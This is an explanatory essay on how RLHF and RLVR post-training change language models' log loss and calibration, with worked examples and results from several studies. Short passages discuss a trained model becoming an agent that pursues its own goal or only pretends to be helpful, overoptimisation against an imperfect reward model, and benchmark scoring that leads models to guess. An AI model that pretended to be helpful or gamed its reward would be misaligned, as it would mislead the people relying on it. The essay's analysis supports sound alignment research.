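The two sides are equal only if every response the base model gives has the same reward, in which case there is nothing to learn. The change also equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the KL divergence from the base model to the new one. In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.07 and the base model's mean reward divided by $b$ is 0.60, so log loss rises by 0.47, from 1.03 to 1.50. (These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, which is 1.44 bits.)

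The change is positive because log loss is strictly proper. The formula also gives its size and shows that log loss rises on some text and falls on other text. It falls on any source whose mean reward is above $b\log Z$, a threshold that always lies between the base model's mean reward and the new model's. In the example, the threshold is 0.54. On a source that gives the rewarded response 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the base model's log loss is 1.19 nats and the new model's is 0.66.

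So the theory predicts that training for reward improves compression of good answers and worsens compression of ordinary text, as long as ordinary text resembles what the base model would have written. Pretraining makes the two similar, but not identical. If human writing earns noticeably higher reward than the base model's imitation of it, for instance because it is more coherent, training for reward could even improve predictions of human text.

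How much log loss rises for each gain in reward also depends on how far training has already gone. The table shows the same example with different penalty weights.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Mean reward | Log loss on the base model's text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 6.83 |

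The early gains in reward add little log loss. When the penalty is heavy, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to $1/b$ and the rise in log loss to $1/b^2$, so halving $b$ from 2 to 1 roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the rise. Lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.1 adds only 0.04 to the mean reward but more than four nats to the log loss, because the unrewarded responses, which make up 70% of the base model's text, become extremely improbable.

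Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the loss per token is much smaller than the loss per response. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, the base model is right half the time and $b$ is 0.01. The optimal model is then almost always right. A correct response becomes twice as probable, so it takes one bit less to encode. A wrong response takes about 143 more bits, or 0.29 bits per token if it is 500 tokens long. These numbers are only illustrative, but the per-token increase is of the same order of magnitude as the measured perplexity gaps between base and post-trained models. When the reward is right-or-wrong and the base model is already fairly capable, the theory predicts that good answers will take slightly fewer bits and bad answers many more.

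The theory covers only responses to the prompts used in training. A BBC story isn't a response to any of them, so the reward and the penalty don't directly constrain how the model predicts it. If a model had separate parameters for every prompt, reinforcement learning wouldn't change its log loss on news stories. The increase there must come from shared parameters, and the formula doesn't give its size. The theory applies more directly to the chat collections that Li and colleagues tested, whose replies would probably get much lower rewards than an RLHF model's replies to the same prompts.

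### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

Suppose a model has to answer many questions, each with two possible answers. The first answer is right for 60% of the questions, and the model cannot tell which ones. Log loss is lowest, at 0.67 nats, when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.60.

If we now train the same model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a higher $q$ always earns more reward on average. A model that gives the first answer with probability $q$ is right $0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$ of the time, which increases with $q$. At $q=0.60$ the model is right 52% of the time. At $q=0.99$ it is right 59.8% of the time, but its log loss is 1.85 nats, nearly three times its value at 0.60. Raising $q$ to 1 would add another 0.2 percentage points and make the log loss infinite.

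This is the same improper scoring rule as in the rain forecast, because a model's chance of giving the right answer is the probability it assigns to that answer.

The checker's score also doesn't depend on any confidence the model expresses in words. A right answer earns 1 whether the model writes that it is 60% sure or 99% sure, and a wrong answer earns 0 either way. For a wrong answer, the log loss is 4.6 nats at 99% confidence but only 0.9 at 60%. A reward that depended in the right way on the probability given to the true answer would not have this problem.

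The model in this example has learned nothing new about the questions. Before training, a program that always took the model's most probable answer would have been right 60% of the time. Training has only made random sampling behave like that program, and so has discarded the information that 40% of the answers are wrong.

A KL penalty weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it. If the model starts with a probability of 0.60, the optimum is 0.69 for $b$ = 0.5 and about 0.99 for $b$ = 0.05. How overconfident real models become in this way has to be measured, because training on many different questions can also improve what a model knows.

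### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, $e^{r/b}$ as the evidence that a response is good, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. The weight $b$ sets how strong the evidence is. Training is then *variational inference*, a standard way to approximate a posterior by finding the closest distribution, in KL divergence, that a given family of models can represent.

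A simple example is a rule that a chatbot must never swear. The ideal model gives zero probability to every response with a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. If 5% of the base model's responses contain a swear word, every clean response becomes 1/0.95 times as probable and takes 0.07 fewer bits to encode, while any response with a swear word has infinite log loss. On this reading, log loss rises because the model is conditioned on a rule that ordinary text doesn't always follow, not because the model is malfunctioning.

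Korbak and colleagues developed this view because they thought the usual one gets the objective wrong. Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to put all probability on whichever response scores highest, which they call *distribution collapse*. They stress that this would be true even if exploration were good and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A model that keeps a full distribution lets users measure its uncertainty, and methods that draw several outputs and combine them often beat the single most probable one. Korbak and colleagues concede, though, that there is a case for collapse in tasks that need only one good output, such as translation or summarisation.

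They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it minimises the divergence, rather than because it maximises reward. Reinforcement learning without a KL term had produced repetitive or less fluent text in many earlier projects, from translation to code generation, and a method that minimised a KL divergence but wasn't equivalent to reinforcement learning had worked about as well as RLHF. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the KL penalty, including the teams behind Magistral and Skywork OR-1, and their models did not collapse into one response. Reward maximisation with checkable answers evidently works better in practice than its theoretical optimum suggests, presumably because training stops long before it reaches that optimum.

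The Bayesian view is useful because it separates two possible errors. Developers can specify the wrong posterior, or they can specify the right one and fail to approximate it. The view also covers both training and methods that leave the model unchanged, such as generating responses and discarding the unacceptable ones, because both are ways to approximate the same posterior.

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and say it doesn't explain why, in Bai and colleagues' RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula does give that relationship under a heavy penalty, because the gain in reward is then roughly proportional to $1/b$ and the divergence to $1/b^2$. However, a training run doesn't exactly follow the optima for successive values of $b$, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

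### Is an RLHF model still a predictor?

If RLHF performs a Bayesian update on a base model, the result might still be a predictor, but of text that meets an extra condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* and describes it as "plausible, but uncertain." Alternatively, RLHF might turn the predictor into some kind of agent that pursues high reward, or another goal, and no longer works by prediction.

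The formula for $\pi^*$ describes only a distribution over outputs, and a predictor and an agent could in principle give the same outputs on every training prompt. The hypothesis also concerns how the model arrives at those outputs, and therefore what it will do on prompts unlike those in training. Hubinger and colleagues care whether a model is a predictor or an agent because the answer affects safety. Developers can make a predictor safer by carefully choosing what it predicts, but changing the condition would not stop an agent from pursuing its own objective.

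Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. If a model that predicts camera images gets a reward of 1 when a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise, maximising the reward is equivalent to conditioning on the presence of a cat. A KL penalty softens the condition, so images without a cat become less probable rather than impossible. Other rewards are ambiguous. A reward for helpfulness might select text by a very helpful assistant, but text by an assistant that pretends to be helpful would get the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards where possible, because these limit how far the update can move the model from the pretrained distribution.

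Training starts from a model that plausibly is a predictor, and a KL penalty or a mixture of pretraining text helps keep it one, which supports the hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could still fail. First, a base model must be able to predict people, who plan and pursue goals, but under RLHF it needs to predict only one very helpful character. Training might therefore keep the ability to plan towards goals and drop the rest of the simulation. Second, a full description of the right character might be more complicated than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward, in which case training might favour the simpler combination.

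They also point to evidence that real models depart from the Bayesian ideal. Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one way of getting a high reward and stop producing equally good alternatives, which is known as *mode collapse*. An exact Bayesian update would preserve the relative odds of equally good responses. Mode collapse doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a badly approximated posterior could also produce it.

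The high perplexity of post-trained models on news stories doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since a predictor of highly rated answers should predict news stories worse. A more informative test would use responses sampled from the base model and reweighted by $e^{r/b}$. If the hypothesis and the approximation both hold, the trained model's log loss on these responses should be lower than the base model's by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$. A positive result would show only that the output distribution is right, not how the model produces it.

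### Where real training departs from the formula

Training never reaches $\pi^*$ exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the shortfall in the objective as the penalty weight times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as in the derivation above. This divergence averages over the trained model's own responses, so responses the model has stopped giving contribute almost nothing to it. In the three-response example, lowering the third response's probability from 0.07 to 0.001 and sharing the difference between the others in proportion reduces the objective only from 0.54 to 0.50. The same change raises log loss on the base model's text from 1.50 to 2.29 nats, because that text contains the third response a fifth of the time. A model can therefore be close to optimal on its training objective and still predict ordinary text much worse than $\pi^*$ would.

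Pretraining has the opposite weakness. Hubinger and colleagues explain that it doesn't stop a model from also producing text that nobody would write. This asymmetry probably contributes to mode collapse.

Many developers also limit the KL divergence by stopping training early, with or without an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe that the exact Bayesian result applies to early stopping. But they cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at the same KL divergence without improving true quality. They infer that the choice between early stopping and an explicit penalty may not matter much in practice.

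Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, is a clear counterexample to the prediction about good answers. Its loss function comes from the formula for $\pi^*$, rearranged so that the ratio of new to old probability replaces the reward. But the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. According to Lambert, training often lowers the probability of both, but lowers the rejected one more. The model then compresses even the preferred answers in its training data worse than before. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

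The reward may also be wrong. In the formula, text that the reward model scores highly takes fewer bits to encode after training, but it may not be the text people like. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that a model that perfectly optimises an imperfect reward still falls short of the best model for the true reward by $b$ times the KL divergence from the first model to the second. Human preferences are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues note that the people who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed only 72% of the time. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one reward model for reinforcement learning and the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first no longer meant higher scores from the second. Training past that point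 can raise log loss on ordinary text without improving the answers.

Without a KL penalty, the formula no longer picks out a single best model. If a problem has many correct solutions, a model that always writes the same one gets as much reward as a model that spreads its probability over all of them as the base model did, but the first model assigns zero probability to the other correct solutions. The objective therefore allows anything from modest to infinite log loss on good answers, and the outcome depends on the optimiser and how long it runs. In short reinforcement learning runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, models trained without a penalty stayed fairly close to their starting point. But Lambert lists longer training runs among the reasons developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty, so that their models could explore further from where they began.

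## What happens to calibration?

Pretraining penalises probabilities that don't match the text, but a right-or-wrong reward does not. We would therefore expect base models to be calibrated and post-trained models to be overconfident. Most measurements show this, but the result depends on which of at least four things researchers mean by the model's "confidence".

### Four kinds of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question is *next-token probability*. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If B gets 0.8, the model's confidence in B is 80%.

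When a model answers an open question, it splits its probability between strings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one string understates the model's confidence in the answer. Researchers can instead sample many answers to the same question and measure the share that agree in meaning. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the *agreement* is 70%.

*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". Users of a chatbot see this and not the probabilities behind it. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. (A hybrid called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads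 off the probability of the word "true".)

*Calibration on running text* covers every token of an ordinary document. Tokens that a model gives a 70% probability should come next 70% of the time. This kind of calibration is the closest to log loss, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that base models usually have it. The studies of post-trained models below all use questions with right answers, so they don't test it. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models spread their probability slightly more widely than base models on human text, so their overconfidence on questions may not extend to news stories.

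### Expected calibration error

Most studies report the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, they group answers into bins by the model's confidence, then find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
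|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

ECE has well-known weaknesses. It depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. A model can also get a perfect score by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, which doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is close to 100% confident in everything, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so ECE falls whenever accuracy rises, even if the confidence is no more informative than before. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* and plot the full distribution of confidence beside the ECE.

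The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is strictly proper, and lower is better. *AUROC* is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Early evidence and temperature scaling

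In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF models looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that changing the temperature corrected much of the miscalibration. *Temperature scaling* raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The answers keep their order, so the model's top choice is right as often as before. If a single temperature fixes the calibration on all questions, the model's original probabilities still separate the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, and their only fault is that they are too extreme.

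OpenAI's GPT-4 report made the problem widely known. It plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model was noticeably less so. Few developers have published anything like it since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Nearly all the newer evidence therefore comes from open models.

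### Why next-token training should calibrate whole answers

The pretraining loss scores one token at a time, which helps explain why pretraining would calibrate a model's next-token probabilities. But the loss contains no term for the meaning of an answer, so it is harder to see why pretraining would also calibrate the agreement among sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation.

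One way to measure calibration is to group a model's answers by meaning, so that every string that amounts to "Paris" is in one class and every string that amounts to "Rome" is in another. The model's confidence is the total probability of its largest class. The model is *semantically calibrated* if, among all questions where this confidence is 70%, that class's answer is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose that on those questions the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model's log loss would fall if the strings in the largest class were scaled down from a combined probability of 70% to 60%, and all other strings were scaled up from 30% to 40%. The correct string would then take 0.22 bits more to encode when the top answer is right, and 0.42 bits less when it is wrong. Since the top answer is right 60% of the time, the change saves an average of 0.03 bits per answer. Nakkiran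 and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no change of this kind would lower its log loss.

Pretraining minimises log loss, so the next step is to assume that it has already found any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Earlier theoretical work proves only a weaker version of this, but the assumption is modest because the model can still be far from the best possible predictor.

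Whether a change is easy to learn depends on whether the model can predict its own answer. The model writes one token at a time, so making Paris less likely means adjusting the probabilities for the first token, which requires estimating how likely the finished answer is to be Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are easy to compute throughout the answer, a small addition to the network can make the change. The estimates concern only what the model will answer, not whether the answer is right.

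This gives three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with RLHF, RLVR or direct preference optimisation need not be, because those methods don't minimise log loss. Even a base model may be miscalibrated when it uses a chain of thought, because on a hard problem it often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

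### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models, from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, and drew 50 answers to each question. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with a chain of thought.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, even below a billion parameters. Calibration did not depend on accuracy either. A small model gets many more questions wrong, but its answers to those questions agree with each other less often.

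Many post-trained models were overconfident. Chain of thought gave poor calibration on the math problems, but there the base models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up much less than 100% of the samples because many individual chains of reasoning went wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. Using the grade-school problems, they trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Models whose add-ons predicted well also tended to be well calibrated. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the comparison of base and post-trained models, because many explanations would predict that post-training worsens calibration.

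Müller and colleagues appear to contradict the result on chain of thought. They report that agreement among samples stays well calibrated even when post-trained models answer science and math questions that need long answers. Differences in method may explain the conflict. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as right or wrong, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues looked at the most common final answer. Müller and colleagues also summarise their results partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if the model is consistently underconfident.

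### Which stage of post-training breaks calibration?

Supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to ruin calibration on questions like those in its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three models from the same lineage: Mistral 7B, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation. The preference-optimised model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

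One model lineage isn't enough to draw a general conclusion, and the other evidence is mixed. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and its ECE on MMLU barely changed, from 0.097 to 0.099. But Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. Supervised fine-tuning can probably harm calibration somewhat, depending on the data, but preference training harmed it more in the one comparison that separates them.

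Reinforcement learning doesn't always noticeably worsen calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with wrong answers and a smaller one for sounding certain, a combination one would expect to be especially bad for calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose only to 0.103, which was not significantly different from the starting model (p = 0.38). The run was short, at 750 steps, and had a KL penalty. Sahoo calls the starting model pretrained but also credits instruction tuning for its resistance to the reward, so the model may already have been instruction-tuned, and most of any damage to its calibration may have happened before this run.

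The calibration of reasoning models varies by developer. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one option, as most instruction-tuned models do. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. In their chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options before settling on one, while gpt-oss and Magistral committed to one early. Müller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of how they were trained, but they had no access to the training details.

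### How large is the change in recent models?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on MMLU for six pairs of base and post-trained models. They ran each post-trained model with and without its chat template, which shows whether the unfamiliar format of a plain prompt causes the miscalibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) covers all four options of each question, not only the one the model chose.

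| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
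| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy and worsened calibration in every pair. Using the template made calibration slightly worse still, so its absence doesn't explain the decline. Within each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one. It also worsened more in Qwen3 4B than in Llama 3.1 8B, as did perplexity.

Qwen3 4B has a high ECE here, but Müller and colleagues report that Qwen3 is well calibrated as a reasoning model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities right after the question, before the model could reason, so the chain of thought may keep the probabilities spread out in Müller and colleagues' study.

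Confidence can also rise when accuracy doesn't. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. They measured the entropy of the answer probabilities on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (all options equally likely). Entropy fell in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, Qwen's fell from 0.43 to 0.13 while its accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7%. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities rose in all nine, even where accuracy improved, as it did for Mistral on common-sense questions. Proskurina and colleagues attribute these changes to instruction tuning, but released Instruct models have usually had preference training or reinforcement learning as well.

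Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence during an RLVR run in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems, without its long reasoning mode, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a math competition with only 30 problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less between answers. To separate overconfidence from the effect of rising accuracy, they measured calibration error using only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy. This error grew from 0.312 to 0.362. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the run shows that RLVR can add to existing overconfidence.

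Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer that appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn of a conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the assistant's answer in all six models. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". They tested all four options of every question, so the effect doesn't depend on the answer being right or on the model having chosen it. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

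### When post-trained models look better calibrated

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports the opposite of the usual result. On 500 grade-school math problems, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.65 for the base model to 0.28 for the Instruct version. The evidence is thin because it covers one small model, and the paper gives the figures in a single sentence without specifying the kind of confidence. Higher accuracy could also explain much of the drop. If both versions nearly always had confidence near 100%, these ECEs would correspond to accuracies of about 35% and 72%, a plausible improvement for a small model on such problems.

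*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) provides a clearer case. Damani, Puri and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. The base model was already badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.53. After RLVR, the ECE was 0.37, but accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, so the ECE equalled the error rate of 37%. The Brier score was also 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that always said it was 100% sure would get the same scores. On six other data sets, where RLVR hardly changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

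The base model's poor calibration is consistent with what Nakkiran and colleagues found, because they measured agreement among answers, whereas Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence. Pretraining text includes many statements like "I'm 90% sure", but these reflect what the writers knew. A model can predict them well even if the number doesn't match its own accuracy.

Post-training can therefore improve the calibration of stated confidence, and in the study by Proskurina and colleagues it lowered the ECE in six of nine comparisons. Some base models had been very underconfident. On a set of easy science questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 82% of the time but gave an average confidence of 49%. The Instruct version was right just as often and gave 90%, which cut the ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU, where all six post-trained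 models gave worse-calibrated percentages than their base models. They asked about every option, including wrong ones, so a general increase in confidence hurt calibration more.

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in the RLHF models of the time, which led to the once-common advice to ask an RLHF model for its confidence and ignore its token probabilities. Newer open models don't show this advantage consistently. In the nine results that Proskurina and colleagues report for Instruct models, stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities in eight and the same ECE in one. Müller and colleagues found that most models gave one of a few high percentages, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

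### Why post-trained models still guess

Calibration and truthfulness can conflict. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a base model that predicts text well must sometimes state falsehoods. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument. In its example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

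The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but its output would then differ from the training text, in which people usually give a date. In these two papers, calibration means roughly that the model produces statements to which it assigns a high probability as often as they appear in the training text. A developer who trains a model to write "I don't know" when it lacks the answer gives up some of this calibration on purpose, and the model becomes more reliable.

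According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of grading models works against such training. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so a developer who optimises for these scores will end up with a model that guesses.

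*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and 0 by abstaining. At exactly 90% confidence, the two options are equal. This is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, and it explains why models answer when they should abstain better than why their token probabilities become extreme.

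### Repairing calibration after or during training

Rescaling a trained model's probabilities takes the least compute of any way to improve its calibration. Sahoo used *matrix scaling*, which adjusts the four answer probabilities with a small matrix instead of a single temperature, so it can also change which answer the model chooses. Fitting the matrix on 200 MMLU questions reduced ECE on 800 others by 40% to 64%, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points.

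Rescaling works only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. In the HotpotQA model trained by Damani and colleagues, the probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, so rescaling could help. In their math model the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. That model had usually reached an answer during its chain of thought, and the answer tokens then had probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

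Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

The Brier score is proper, so the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.36, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets zero.

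Log loss would not work here, although it is also proper. With the same 60% chance, the expected reward would be 0.60 minus 0.67 nats, or −0.07. The model would do better by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and saying so, which would earn 0. Giving log loss a smaller weight only moves the problem to harder questions. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score avoids the problem if the weights are right.

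On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, with accuracy of 62.1% versus 63.0%. On math problems, ECE was 0.10 versus 0.26, and accuracy was 72.7% versus 72.9%. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where ECE was 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on math. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before the math training lowered the math-trained model's ECE on those subjects to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

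Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On five math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was 4.3 percentage points less accurate when trained with RLCR than with their own method, which matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. They argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident, because training for accuracy raises average confidence and training for calibration has to lower it. Training for accuracy raises confidence because it shifts probability towards right answers, which tend to be the ones the model is confident in. However, their derivation holds the accuracy target fixed, so it ignores that better accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their argument is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, because it concerns the direction of each training step, while the proof concerns the best model that training could reach.

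DCPO, the method Ma and colleagues propose, trains reasoning and confidence separately. The model writes its solution and then its confidence. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the solution, and the reward for calibration affects only the tokens of the confidence statement. RLVR already samples a group of answers to each problem, so DCPO also compares the stated confidence with the share of the group that is right. If 6 of 8 answers are right, the target is 75%, which is a much steadier signal than a single success or failure. Averaged over the five benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128, and accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues ran the RLCR comparison on a different model from the one its developers used. In the developers' own tests on their training subjects, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the effect of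 a combined reward on accuracy probably depends on the model and the settings.

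## Must a model that acts well predict text badly?

Post-training makes current models worse at predicting text, and Li and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this loss entirely. A predictor's probabilities have to reflect the real uncertainty of human text. But an agent, by which they mean a model that writes towards a goal, has to carry out plans that run over hundreds of tokens, which it can do only if its own later tokens are largely predictable. Turning a predictor into an agent should therefore narrow the range of text it produces.

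### Why a plan needs a predictable future

Suppose a model can open an answer in two ways. A vague opening leads to an answer worth 0.7, whatever follows. An opening that promises three reasons leads to an answer worth 1 if the model then gives exactly three, and 0 otherwise. The vague opening is better if the model follows through 60% of the time, but the specific opening is better if it follows through 95% of the time. A model whose later tokens are unpredictable therefore has less reason to start an ambitious plan.

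Li and colleagues make the same point with the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. The equation defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the situations that may follow. If the next situation is drawn at random regardless of the action, planning is useless. An agent that can choose its next situation does at least as well as one that gets a random draw from the same options. When a language model writes, much of the randomness comes from its own sampling, so training for reward can improve the model's plans by removing that randomness.

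Long answers also suffer from compounding error. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of being a slip that ruins the answer, an answer of $n$ tokens succeeds with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

At $e$ = 1%, an answer of 500 tokens succeeds only 0.7% of the time. At 0.1% it succeeds 61% of the time, and a success rate of 90% requires a slip rate of about 0.02%. (Li and colleagues print the chance of at least one error as $1-P(\text{error})^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length. The correct form is $1-(1-P(\text{error}))^{\ell}$. With the printed version, errors would become more likely as each token became more reliable.)

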